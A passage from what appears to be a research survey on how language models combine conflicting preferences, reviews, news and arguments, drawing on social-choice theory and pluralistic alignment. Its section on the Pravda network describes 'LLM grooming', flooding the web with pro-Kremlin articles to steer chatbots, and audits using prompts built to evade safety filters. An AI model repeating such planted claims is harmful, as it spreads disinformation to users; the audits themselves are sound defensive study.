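The models rarely pointed out that the answer depended on a choice of rule. They recommended a single option in 93 to 98 percent of Du's conflicting profiles when the prompt did not mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, and in all of them when the user delegated that decision. When the user kept the decision and told the model to ask when reasonable approaches might give different answers, GPT recommended an option in only one of 1,200 cases, and Claude and Qwen never did. Instead, the models explained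 which approach led to which option and asked the user to pick.

When the user kept control, the models still recommended the option that both people liked best in 83 to 100 percent of cases. Their rates varied much more when the two people had different favourites but the additive rule and least misery selected the same option. Claude then made a recommendation 65 percent of the time, Qwen 20 percent and GPT 1 percent. GPT's low rate is defensible, because other reasonable rules might still select a different option.

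*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports a similar tendency with a single person's preferences. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given someone's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking did not determine the answer, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the other contained 20 items, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude to choose that option on questions that had an answer.

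### Dividing goods and tasks

Experiments on dividing resources show that the form of the question also affects which rule a model appears to follow. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on dividing goods between people who value them differently. Unless the prompt asked for fairness, the models maximised total value, as the additive rule does. When they had to work out the fairest division themselves, they often produced one in which nobody would prefer another person's share, but rarely minimised inequality. GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the most equal division when given a list to choose from.

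The same paper gives an example that separates equality from least misery. One division gives two people goods they value at 80 and 40, the highest possible total. Another gives them 45 and 65, which has the highest possible minimum, and a third gives them 35 each. In the restaurant example, B has both the highest minimum and equal ratings, so a model that chooses B could be applying either rule.

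Asking a model to be fair does not determine which rule it applies. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) found that several models told to be fair favoured collective welfare over equal benefits. Models applied a specific criterion most reliably when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness". In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), each model played one of several pirates sharing a treasure. The criteria in the models' reasoning depended mainly on whether the prompt asked if their share was acceptable or if they wanted to swap it, rather than on the properties of the division.

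Labels such as "utilitarian" can also overstate how closely models follow a rule. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign a long series of tasks to 12 recipients of different ability, and concluded that most models put productivity before equality. But the models' returns, measured as successes relative to cost, ranged from 35 to 69, compared with 122 for a simple procedure that favoured the most productive recipients. The models also spread the work more equally than that procedure. Limiting the length of the models' reasoning made the allocations less equal, while threats and temptations in the prompt made them more equal.

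### The limits of two people and two rules

Majority and arbitration operators differ in whether additional supporters change the result, which an audit with only two people cannot test. Two people with different favourites also have no majority, so Du's results do not show whether the models would follow a majority in a larger group.

Numerical ratings remove another ambiguity found in ordinary requests. If someone writes "I'm not keen on sushi, but I could live with it", the model has to judge how strong the objection is, so an unexpected recommendation could come from either its aggregation rule or its reading of the sentence. Du also notes that the MovieLens users rated films separately, not for a joint decision, and that the comparison treats one person's four stars as equal to another's.

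The people in a real group may not have equal standing either. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with users of different authority, but a stated policy, such as giving priority to the more senior user, determined the correct outcome. They left the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

### Measuring principles by degree

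Another approach is to ask how often a system respects basic principles of collective choice, without first guessing its rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating an entire AI system as a social choice function, which takes people's preferences and returns one outcome. In their notation,

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of the n people affected, and Y is the output. Their principles include anonymity and two that compare the output with the alternatives:

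- *Unanimity*: the system does not return an output if everyone prefers another available one.
- *Pareto efficiency*: the system does not return an output if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

Suppose a fourth restaurant has a 4 from Ann and a 5 from Ben. Recommending it would violate Pareto efficiency but not unanimity, because Ann prefers B and Ben has no preference between the two.

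Since the outputs of AI systems vary, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations over many test cases instead of demanding perfect compliance. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) used a similar measure for neural networks that act as voting rules, counting only the profiles to which a principle applies. Including other profiles would inflate the compliance rate. For example, if a system passes over a unanimous favourite in 10 of the 200 profiles that have one, it complies in 95 percent of them. Adding 800 profiles without a unanimous favourite would raise the figure to 99 percent.

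Open-ended answers are harder to score because nobody can compare a reply with every other possible reply. Bachmann and colleagues propose comparing it either with a sample of alternatives or with a baseline, the reply the system gives when it receives no preferences. If everyone prefers the baseline, taking their preferences into account has made the outcome worse. The paper is a proposal and includes no measurements.

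Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity perfectly, and that people whom a decision affects more may deserve more weight. A researcher could test anonymity by swapping Ann's and Ben's ratings and checking whether the recommendation changes. But Du's models changed 8 to 20 percent of their recommendations even when the prompt stayed the same, so only a higher rate of change would indicate unequal treatment.

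These scores also do little to identify a rule, because the additive rule and least misery both satisfy anonymity and unanimity. Pareto efficiency separates them only when least misery produces a tie, as it does between ratings of 5 and 5 and ratings of 5 and 8. Bachmann and colleagues' majority criterion, under which an option that most people like best should win, can distinguish the rules better in larger groups. In a group of Ann and two people who share Ben's ratings, most people like C best, and the additive rule chooses it, while least misery still chooses B.

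## Observations of summaries and deployed assistants

People ask assistants to summarise reviews, find a fact in the news or explain a controversy far more often than they give them a table of ratings, and in these tasks the sources disagree in prose. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries of film reviews represent the critics' disagreements better if a program merges the opinions before a language model starts writing. The study used 914 films from Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 short reviews per film.

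### Merging film reviews before writing

In their method, a Qwen2.5 model first scores each review on seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and pacing, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A program then finds the combination of seven yes-or-no verdicts with the smallest total distance from the critics' scores, and averages any combinations that tie. Finally, a language model turns the verdicts into a summary.

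The merging step that Aghaebe and colleagues present as an alternative to majority voting gives the same result as proposition-wise majority if every score is 0 or 1, because no integrity constraint links the seven aspects. With intermediate scores, an aspect gets a positive verdict when its average is above one half. If 90 critics mention the script, a 50–40 split in its favour and a 90–0 split both give a positive verdict, and the model that writes the summary cannot distinguish the two cases.

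The main baseline, adapted from a method called Fusion-of-N, gives a model all the reviews and prompts it to write a summary that reflects the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of ten. "Contrast" measures whether a summary shows the critics' disagreements, and "prevalence" measures whether it shows how common each opinion is.

| Model | Contrast, from reviews | Contrast, after merging | Prevalence, from reviews | Prevalence, after merging |
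|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |

Merging helped the two Llama models a lot, but partly by preventing failures. When summarizing the reviews of the film *The Words* directly, both produced code or coding instructions instead of a summary. The Qwen scores hardly changed, and GPT-5 did worse after merging. GPT-5's direct summary of *The Words* included the critics' main complaints and some praise for the acting. The researchers also read summaries of 50 films and found that GPT-5's direct summaries distinguished majority and minority views most systematically.

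Summaries written without a merging step therefore do not always hide disagreement, and the prompt makes a large difference. Qwen3 14B's contrast score on the same reviews was 6.36 with the Fusion-of-N prompt but only 2.66 with a second baseline, which has the model answer questions about the reviews first.

The contrast scores after merging are suspiciously high, since the verdicts indicate disagreement on an aspect only when the critics tie. The grader may have counted contrasts between aspects, such as fine acting in a badly written film, as disagreements among critics.

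### Conflicting news in five languages

Unlike a summary, a short factual answer often has no room for two opinions. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two contradictory sentences in collections of real news articles of up to 25,000 words. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of a fictional band, and the other John Ashwren. The sentences and articles were in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, usually with two languages in each collection. Twelve models then answered questions such as who the singer was.

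At both 1,000 and 25,000 words, no model mentioned both names in more than 1 percent of its 2,400 answers. GPT-5.2 never did so in the short collections and did so 13 times in the long ones. Östling and Kurfalı had instructed models to answer with only the full name, which partly explains these low rates. When they removed that instruction in a smaller set of tests, models noticed more conflicts but still missed a large majority. They also set reasoning models to their lowest effort level. They cite other research in which leading models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions when prompted to find them, so models miss conflicts partly because they don't look for them.

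To measure language preferences, the researchers swapped the languages of the two sentences and left the names and positions unchanged. If the model's answer switched to the other name, it had followed the language. Three patterns emerged:

- Models avoided information in Russian at every length. In the longest collections, when language decided the answer, the estimated overall odds favoured English over Russian by somewhere between 7 and 38 to 1.
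- Models favoured Chinese in the longest collections, though the evidence for a preference over Turkish was weaker. In the shortest collections, they had no clear preference between Chinese and English.
- Many models favoured information in the language of the question. GPT-5 Nano chose the Russian sentence almost only when the question was in Russian.

Models from China and Western countries had similar preferences, although those of the Chinese models were somewhat stronger and included a slight bias against English. The models had no corresponding difficulty when the whole collection was in Russian, so a poor grasp of Russian does not explain the results.

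Language determined GPT-5 Mini's choice in 97 of 120 comparisons between English and Russian, or about 81 percent, and 93 of those 97 choices favoured the same language. Other models and language pairs had lower counts. Östling and Kurfalı conclude that language decided fewer than 10 percent of cases, but they compare the 97 with a maximum of 1,200, which is the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs together.

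These preferences violate anonymity. The preference for the question's language resembles the linear pool that pretraining implies, in which a Russian question gives more weight to Russian texts. The linear pool does not explain why models avoid Russian overall. The study cannot show whether models follow majorities, because each collection had one sentence on each side.

### Arguments about controversial questions

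Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) varied the balance of sources on questions of opinion in *MILLSTONE*. They used 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, such as whether cities should remove historic statues. They gave models human-written arguments from one side only, from both sides equally, or in a ratio of three to one, and the models had to pick a side. Five models answered questions on all 107 debates, and four more answered questions on the ten most divisive.

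Models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, roughly in proportion to its share of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about statues followed this pattern only loosely. It split evenly when given no arguments and took the supported side in at least 97 percent of runs when given arguments from one side only. With a three-to-one ratio, majority rule would always pick the larger side, and an equal-weight linear pool would pick it 75 percent of the time. Haiku picked it in 93.3 percent of runs when most arguments favoured removal and in 59.4 percent when most opposed it.

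A single argument could also outweigh three others. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, when shown only arguments against it. With one argument in favour included, it did so in only 6.7 percent of runs. A linear pool would have to give that one argument 93 percent of the weight to produce this result. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue.

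Some arguments backfired, which linear pooling again cannot explain. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

Documents can determine whether a model takes a position. Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side on gun control in 83.3 percent of runs when the prompt contained no arguments, but it never refused when the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. All nine models tested are now old, and none had to search for its own sources. Still, an assistant that finds only one side's arguments could present that side as its own view.

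### Two audits of the Pravda network

Audits of assistants with web access include the search step. The best-known of these audits concern the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its sites have few human readers. Some researchers suspect that its operators aim to influence chatbots through the volume of articles, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*.

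NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots for *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025). It put 15 false claims from the Pravda network to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither. Fifty-six responses linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

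*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found far lower rates. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) referred to Pravda sites.

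The two figures measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its coding scheme, and that some of its prompts aimed to evade safety filters. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. The questions were also worded differently. In its example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. In the Harvard audit, the question was whether he had banned it, and Alyukov and colleagues report that this wording produced no references to Pravda. By the time of the audit, NewsGuard's rebuttal had been online for six weeks, so the chatbots may also have had better sources to find.

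Even when a chatbot did not endorse a false claim, it could make the Pravda network seem more credible than it was. Of the 30 responses that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, about a third presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

### Repeated text or missing rebuttals

NewsGuard attributes its results to the volume of Pravda's articles and to techniques that raise their position in search results. Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. Their prompts covered three widely debunked claims, five claims from NewsGuard's audit and five obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. All 34 references to Pravda appeared in responses to the NewsGuard and obscure prompts.

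These explanations imply different ways of combining sources. If volume matters in itself, the model counts repeated text, as many small models did in the controlled experiments. If the problem is a data void, the model has no opposing claim to count, and any rule that satisfies unanimity will accept the only claim available. Suppose the search returns copies of one Pravda story and independent articles that rebut it:

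| Documents retrieved | A model that counts texts | A model that counts independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies, no rebuttal | repeats the claim | repeats the claim |
| Ten copies, two rebuttals | repeats the claim | rejects the claim |
| One copy, two rebuttals | rejects the claim | rejects the claim |

Only the middle row separates the two rules. The Harvard audit's obscure prompts probably resemble the top row, and its widely debunked claims may resemble the bottom row, because many reputable outlets had covered them. The audit's results therefore fit the data-void explanation but do not show that the chatbots ignore repetition.

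Both explanations can also be true. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, describes how a narrative that has saturated fringe outlets can fill a data void. Repetition then helps get the claim into the search results, and the assistant accepts it because no result rebuts it.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits suggest that chatbots usually reject state propaganda, though their methods differ too much from NewsGuard's for a direct comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, using 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses.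 Four search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, where the relevant links offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many responses classed as failures still gave useful context.

One mistake in the NPR test shows how a false source label can cause errors in a system that gives more weight to established sources. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine.

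Other evidence from 2026 supports the data-void explanation only in part. According to Abu-Fadel, Morgan Wack and colleagues found that models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the others. The fact-checks may have caused the difference, but fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent claims, which other reliable outlets are more likely to cover. A published rebuttal is also not always enough to prevent misinformation. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, several gave misinformation both before and after it published its fact-checks.

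### What stands between the sources and the answer

An outside auditor rarely knows which documents reached the model. The search engine selects and ranks a handful of pages. If it returns ten copies of a Pravda story and no rebuttal, even a model that weighs sources perfectly may repeat the claim. If the developer blocks Pravda's domains, a model that counts every copy as a vote may seem unaffected by repetition. NewsGuard points out that such blocks are hard to maintain, because the network keeps adding domains and the same claims appear elsewhere.

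Citations only partly show what the model read or used. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. A study cited by Abu-Fadel found that the linked pages did not support about 11 percent of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

Hidden instructions may also change how a system handles conflict. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real questions to companies' document-search systems, including 309 cases with contradictory documents, many of them artificial. Thirteen models recognised the conflict in 18.5 percent (GPT-4.1) to 44.3 percent (DeepSeek-R1) of these cases. Recognition was generally much higher when the prompt included rules for dealing with missing or conflicting evidence. Miao and colleagues did not assign these rules at random, so other differences between the cases may have contributed.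 But if the rules do increase recognition, two assistants with the same model and documents could differ in whether they mention a disagreement, and their users would not see why.

An assistant's answers to the same question can also vary at random. In 17 percent of comparisons in the Harvard audit, Gemini's responses to the same question differed in whether they supported the false claim. The rate was 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. A single response per question is therefore weak evidence even about one assistant's behaviour.

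Developers could resolve much of this by giving auditors the retrieved pages, the filters and the full instructions for each response. Auditors could then rerun the same model on the same pages, remove the copies or add a rebuttal, and see whether the answer changes.

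## What this means for value pluralism

When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, many developers keep only the majority's choice before they train the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this step changes the aggregation rule. Training on the actual shares ranks answers by their Borda count, while training on majority choices ranks them by Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins. In the example of five people who rank three colours, switching to majority choices changes the winner from red to blue, and no fact about colours makes either result correct. Developers who make this switch are putting majority support ahead of broad acceptability, even if they think of it as data cleaning.

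### Truth and fairness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out two defences of majority rule, one based on truth and the other on fairness. The first uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of competent judges with unrelated errors is usually right. This defence applies only if there is a correct answer independent of the vote. The second uses a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952, which doesn't involve truth. It shows that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour.

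If there are moral truths, the jury theorem could apply to moral questions too. But we can't check people's records on moral questions the way we can check a forecaster's record against the weather. If people are wrong more often than not, as in a society where most accept a grave injustice, the theorem implies that a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The defence from truth is therefore weak for moral questions even if moral truths exist, and it fails completely if they don't.

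Reasons such as fairness, the protection of minorities and consent support different rules. May's conditions treat people equally, but they don't account for how much each person has at stake, and they allow the same minority to lose every vote. Someone who wants to protect minorities might require two-thirds support for any decision that restricts people. That requirement treats the two options differently, as the presumption of innocence does. Someone who thinks a decision needs the consent of everyone it affects will require unanimity.

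A formula that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) discuss in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* turns part of this disagreement into a single number, α. If n people give an option the ratings j₁ to jₙ, its score is

((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

The score equals the average rating at α = 0, approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and approaches the lowest rating as α grows without limit. Ann and Ben rated restaurant A at 9 and 3 and restaurant B at 5 and 5. A scores higher when α is below about 1.26, and B scores higher above that. The ratings can't determine α, because it expresses how much extra weight the less satisfied person deserves.

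Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that aggregating people's preferences cannot replace moral reasoning and only moves the moral decisions to where they are harder to see. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* lists three of these decisions: whose views count (standing), how designers find out what those views are (measurement), and how they combine them (aggregation). Designers have to make these decisions in advance, because an AI system can't learn the answers from people until someone has decided which people it should learn from.

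### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully adopts whatever perspective someone specifies.
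- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply covers the case for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steerable model, if told to prioritize people with limited mobility, argues from that priority. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model gives each position in the same share of its replies.

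Each form avoids the impossibility theorems by giving up something different:

| Form | Reply in the case of the three judges | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | all three opinions, without a verdict | a complete collective result |
| Steerable | the opinion of whichever judge the user names | the influence of the other sources |
| Distributional | each judge's opinion in a third of replies | a stable collective answer |

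An Overton-pluralistic reply is of limited use to someone who has to decide whether the defendant pays. It also requires deciding first which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They acknowledge that a badly chosen range of answers creates false balance, and suggest that models state how much support each answer has.

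Steering restricts the sources a model draws on to a chosen perspective, so the result is consistent if that perspective is consistent. A single judge's opinion is, but a label such as "conservative" or "Catholic" covers many people who disagree, and their majority views on different questions can contradict each other, as the judges' do. Steering with a broad label also makes stereotyped answers more likely.

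Distributional pluralism amounts to sampling from a linear pool. Each reply is internally consistent if the model samples a whole position at once, but two people who ask the same question can get opposite answers by chance, and neither learns of the other answer. Harmful opinions appear in proportion to how many people hold them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a society's distribution of opinion partly reflects its inequalities, so copying that distribution can reproduce existing exclusions.

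A model can't fully achieve all three at once. A view that 5 percent of people hold might get its own paragraph in every Overton-pluralistic reply, but a distributional model would mention it in one reply in twenty.

### How well models achieve them

Evidence is thinnest for Overton pluralism. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specified both a pluralistic goal and a real group of people to compare the model with. Only four of these concerned Overton pluralism, and none of the four examined particular countries or subgroups.

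The largest related study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures approval rather than coverage. In it, 7,434 people in the United States rated AI replies to questions, based on real Reddit posts, about 20 political issues. Five models replied in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote replies that took one side, and "balanced" replies with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The table shows average approval, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

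| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Both sides rated the balanced reply 0.06 lower than a reply that argued their own side, and 0.21 higher than one that argued against them. Stray and colleagues define the neutral reply in two steps. They keep only the replies for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, then choose the one that comes closest to equal approval. This resembles an arbitration operator, because the size of each side doesn't affect the result. The balanced reply met this definition on 60 percent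 of the issues, and no other type of reply met it on more than 15 percent.

A reply that both sides approve of can still leave out a third position. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints models cover and how politically neutral they are, so neither can be used to measure the other. Models also had trouble telling viewpoints apart on *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark built from online debates on 100 controversial topics. They overestimated the number of distinct opinions and misread passages that concede a point to the other side.

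Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend scoring both coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views and a model lists six, including three of those four, its coverage is 75 percent and its validity is 50 percent. Listing more views can raise coverage while lowering validity.

For steerable pluralism, a model's answers have to move closer to what a group's members say, and they should stay the same on questions where groups agree. A change alone is not enough, because the new answers may reflect a stereotype of the group. Correct decisions are not enough either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models adopt an organisation's own way of weighing evidence. In one field, models that differed greatly in how far they did so reached similar accuracy, so their decisions did not show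 whose values they were applying.

Sorensen and colleagues published the best-known measurements of distributional pluralism in 2024, using models that are now old. They compared the models' answers with survey responses using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. After alignment training, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. By comparison, the distance between US and Japanese respondents was only 0.26. The trained models also concentrated their probability on fewer answers, which is consistent with training having moved them from sampling from a pool of views towards choosing one.

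Using several assistants may not restore the missing range of views. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), Röttger and colleagues found that models from different providers have consistent and convergent biases on political topics.

A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still seriously misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures is wrong about both groups but still matches the overall share of 50 percent.

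### Four positions on what models should do

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose the rule openly, using the methods of social choice theory. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several possible replies to each prompt, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate each reply, and the developer aggregates the predicted ratings of a representative population. The rule could also select several replies that together represent the voters, and the model could present these as a list, much like an Overton-pluralistic reply.

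An example in their paper supplies material for the main objection. Twenty-three voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Borda count selects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, which the ranked pairs method resolves by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Anyone who knows the rankings can therefore choose the winner by choosing the rule. Social choice theory describes the properties of each rule but does not determine which properties matter most, so someone still has to make the value choice that Baum and Slavkovik worry about.

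Developers apply some rule in any case, and An and Du note that they usually don't examine what it implies. People can criticise and replace a rule if they know what it is. Developers can also choose one that resists a known form of abuse. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6. If the system uses the average, the first evaluator can lower the score from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. The median would stay at 6.

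A different approach is to let users choose the rule case by case. Du's audit suggests this is practical, since models told to leave the choice to the user nearly always explained the options instead of picking one. Conitzer and colleagues also consider separate AI systems for groups with different values.

Letting users choose the aggregation rule is harder to justify when a decision affects people who are not in the conversation. A manager who asks an assistant how to divide unpopular shifts could choose whichever rule gives the result they prefer. A government may need one system for all its citizens. Stray and colleagues add that one source everyone trusts is better than several conflicting ones, each trusted by a different hostile group. Defenders of user choice can answer that developers should limit it. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, favour models that people can steer freely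 within an acceptable range. Defenders can also suggest that the people affected by a shared decision agree on a rule before they know which option it favours. Both answers leave part of the decision to a collective, so user choice works best where the consequences fall mainly on the user.

Others would keep the disagreement visible instead of merging the views. This avoids imposing one side's values, but a system that has to act cannot always do it. Baum and Slavkovik describe an automated moderator that must either keep or remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which documents the horrors of war but shows a naked child. Listing views can also involve merging them. In Modular Pluralism, a method that *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, models for different communities contribute their perspectives, and another model combines them into one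 summary.

Someone who holds this position can reply that only the action needs to be settled, not the reasons for it. The moderator could leave the photograph online and record that people disagree about why, just as a court using the conclusion-based procedure can reach a verdict while its judges disagree about the reasons. This works when people with different values can accept the same action. When they can't, the system needs a default while they argue, and any default favours some people over others.

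The most radical position is that some values should not be traded against others at all. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers who accept value pluralism consider values *incommensurable*, with no common scale to measure them, and that most of machine learning is incompatible with this view. If a reward adds up scores for honesty and kindness, a large enough gain in kindness can make up for any lie. A developer could instead treat honesty as an integrity constraint, which excludes dishonest replies however kind they are.

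But two such constraints can conflict, leaving no permitted option. Whatever the system does, including nothing, sacrifices one of the values, so critics argue that a trade-off is unavoidable. Defenders reply that choosing between values doesn't require measuring them against each other. A person who breaks a promise to help a friend in need doesn't have to believe in an exchange rate between promises and friendship, and may still owe an apology. Baum and Slavkovik likewise treat the handling of dilemmas as part of a machine's moral competence, whether it picks the least objectionable option, asks for outside input or defers action. This defence is more convincing for a single hard choice than for an assistant that answers the same kind of question millions of times, because a stable pattern of choices works like an exchange rate in practice.

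### Documents are not voters

All four positions concern conflicts among people, but a language model learns mostly from documents. The mathematics still applies to documents. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the voters in social choice theory need not be human, and suggest that ethical principles could serve as voters to rank an AI system's replies. The fairness arguments are harder to apply, because nobody owes web pages equal treatment.

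People who wrote the training text may be owed some influence over a model's values, but text represents people very unequally. Suppose a fifth of the population holds a certain view and writes nine times as much about it, per person, as everyone else. That view makes up 69 percent of the text on the question, and a model that matches frequencies gives it a probability of 69 percent. People who write nothing have no influence. Many documents are also poor evidence of their writers' values, because people write to entertain, to sell something or to describe opinions they reject.

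Repetition makes the problem worse. A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by voting under several names. Public elections prevent this by registering voters, but nobody registers authors, so a network like Pravda can publish the same claim on many websites.

Annotators are more like voters, but duplicates can distort their votes too. Suppose 52 people prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 an Indian one. If someone lists the two floors of the Indian restaurant as separate options, and everyone slightly prefers its ground floor, the Borda count gives the ground floor 148 points, the Chinese restaurant 104 and the upper floor 48. The minority's restaurant now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect the same problem in preference data, because a model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases has little to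 do with what people want.

Annotators also differ from an electorate because developers recruit them and choose the replies they compare. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. But a perfectly representative system would give people a new reason to manipulate public opinion. Seth Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also try to change who belongs to the society, for example through fertility policy.

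### One moral question under three rules

Suppose we ask 100 people whether abortion on request should be legal early in pregnancy and whether it should be legal late. Of these, 55 say yes to both, 10 say yes only to early abortion, and 35 say no to both. Nobody would allow late abortion but not early abortion, so the constraint excludes that combination.

| Answer | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
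| Majority: legal at both stages | the 55, who get exactly their view | the 35, who get the opposite of theirs |
| Arbitration: legal early only | the 10, who get exactly their view, and the 35, who avoid the opposite of theirs | the 55, who lose half of what they wanted |
| Range of views: all three positions | the 45, whose views appear beside the majority's | anyone who needs a verdict, and the 55, whose view no longer prevails |

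The majority answer can depend on a few people. If six of the 55 turned against late abortion, only 49 people would support it, and the majority answer would become "legal early only".

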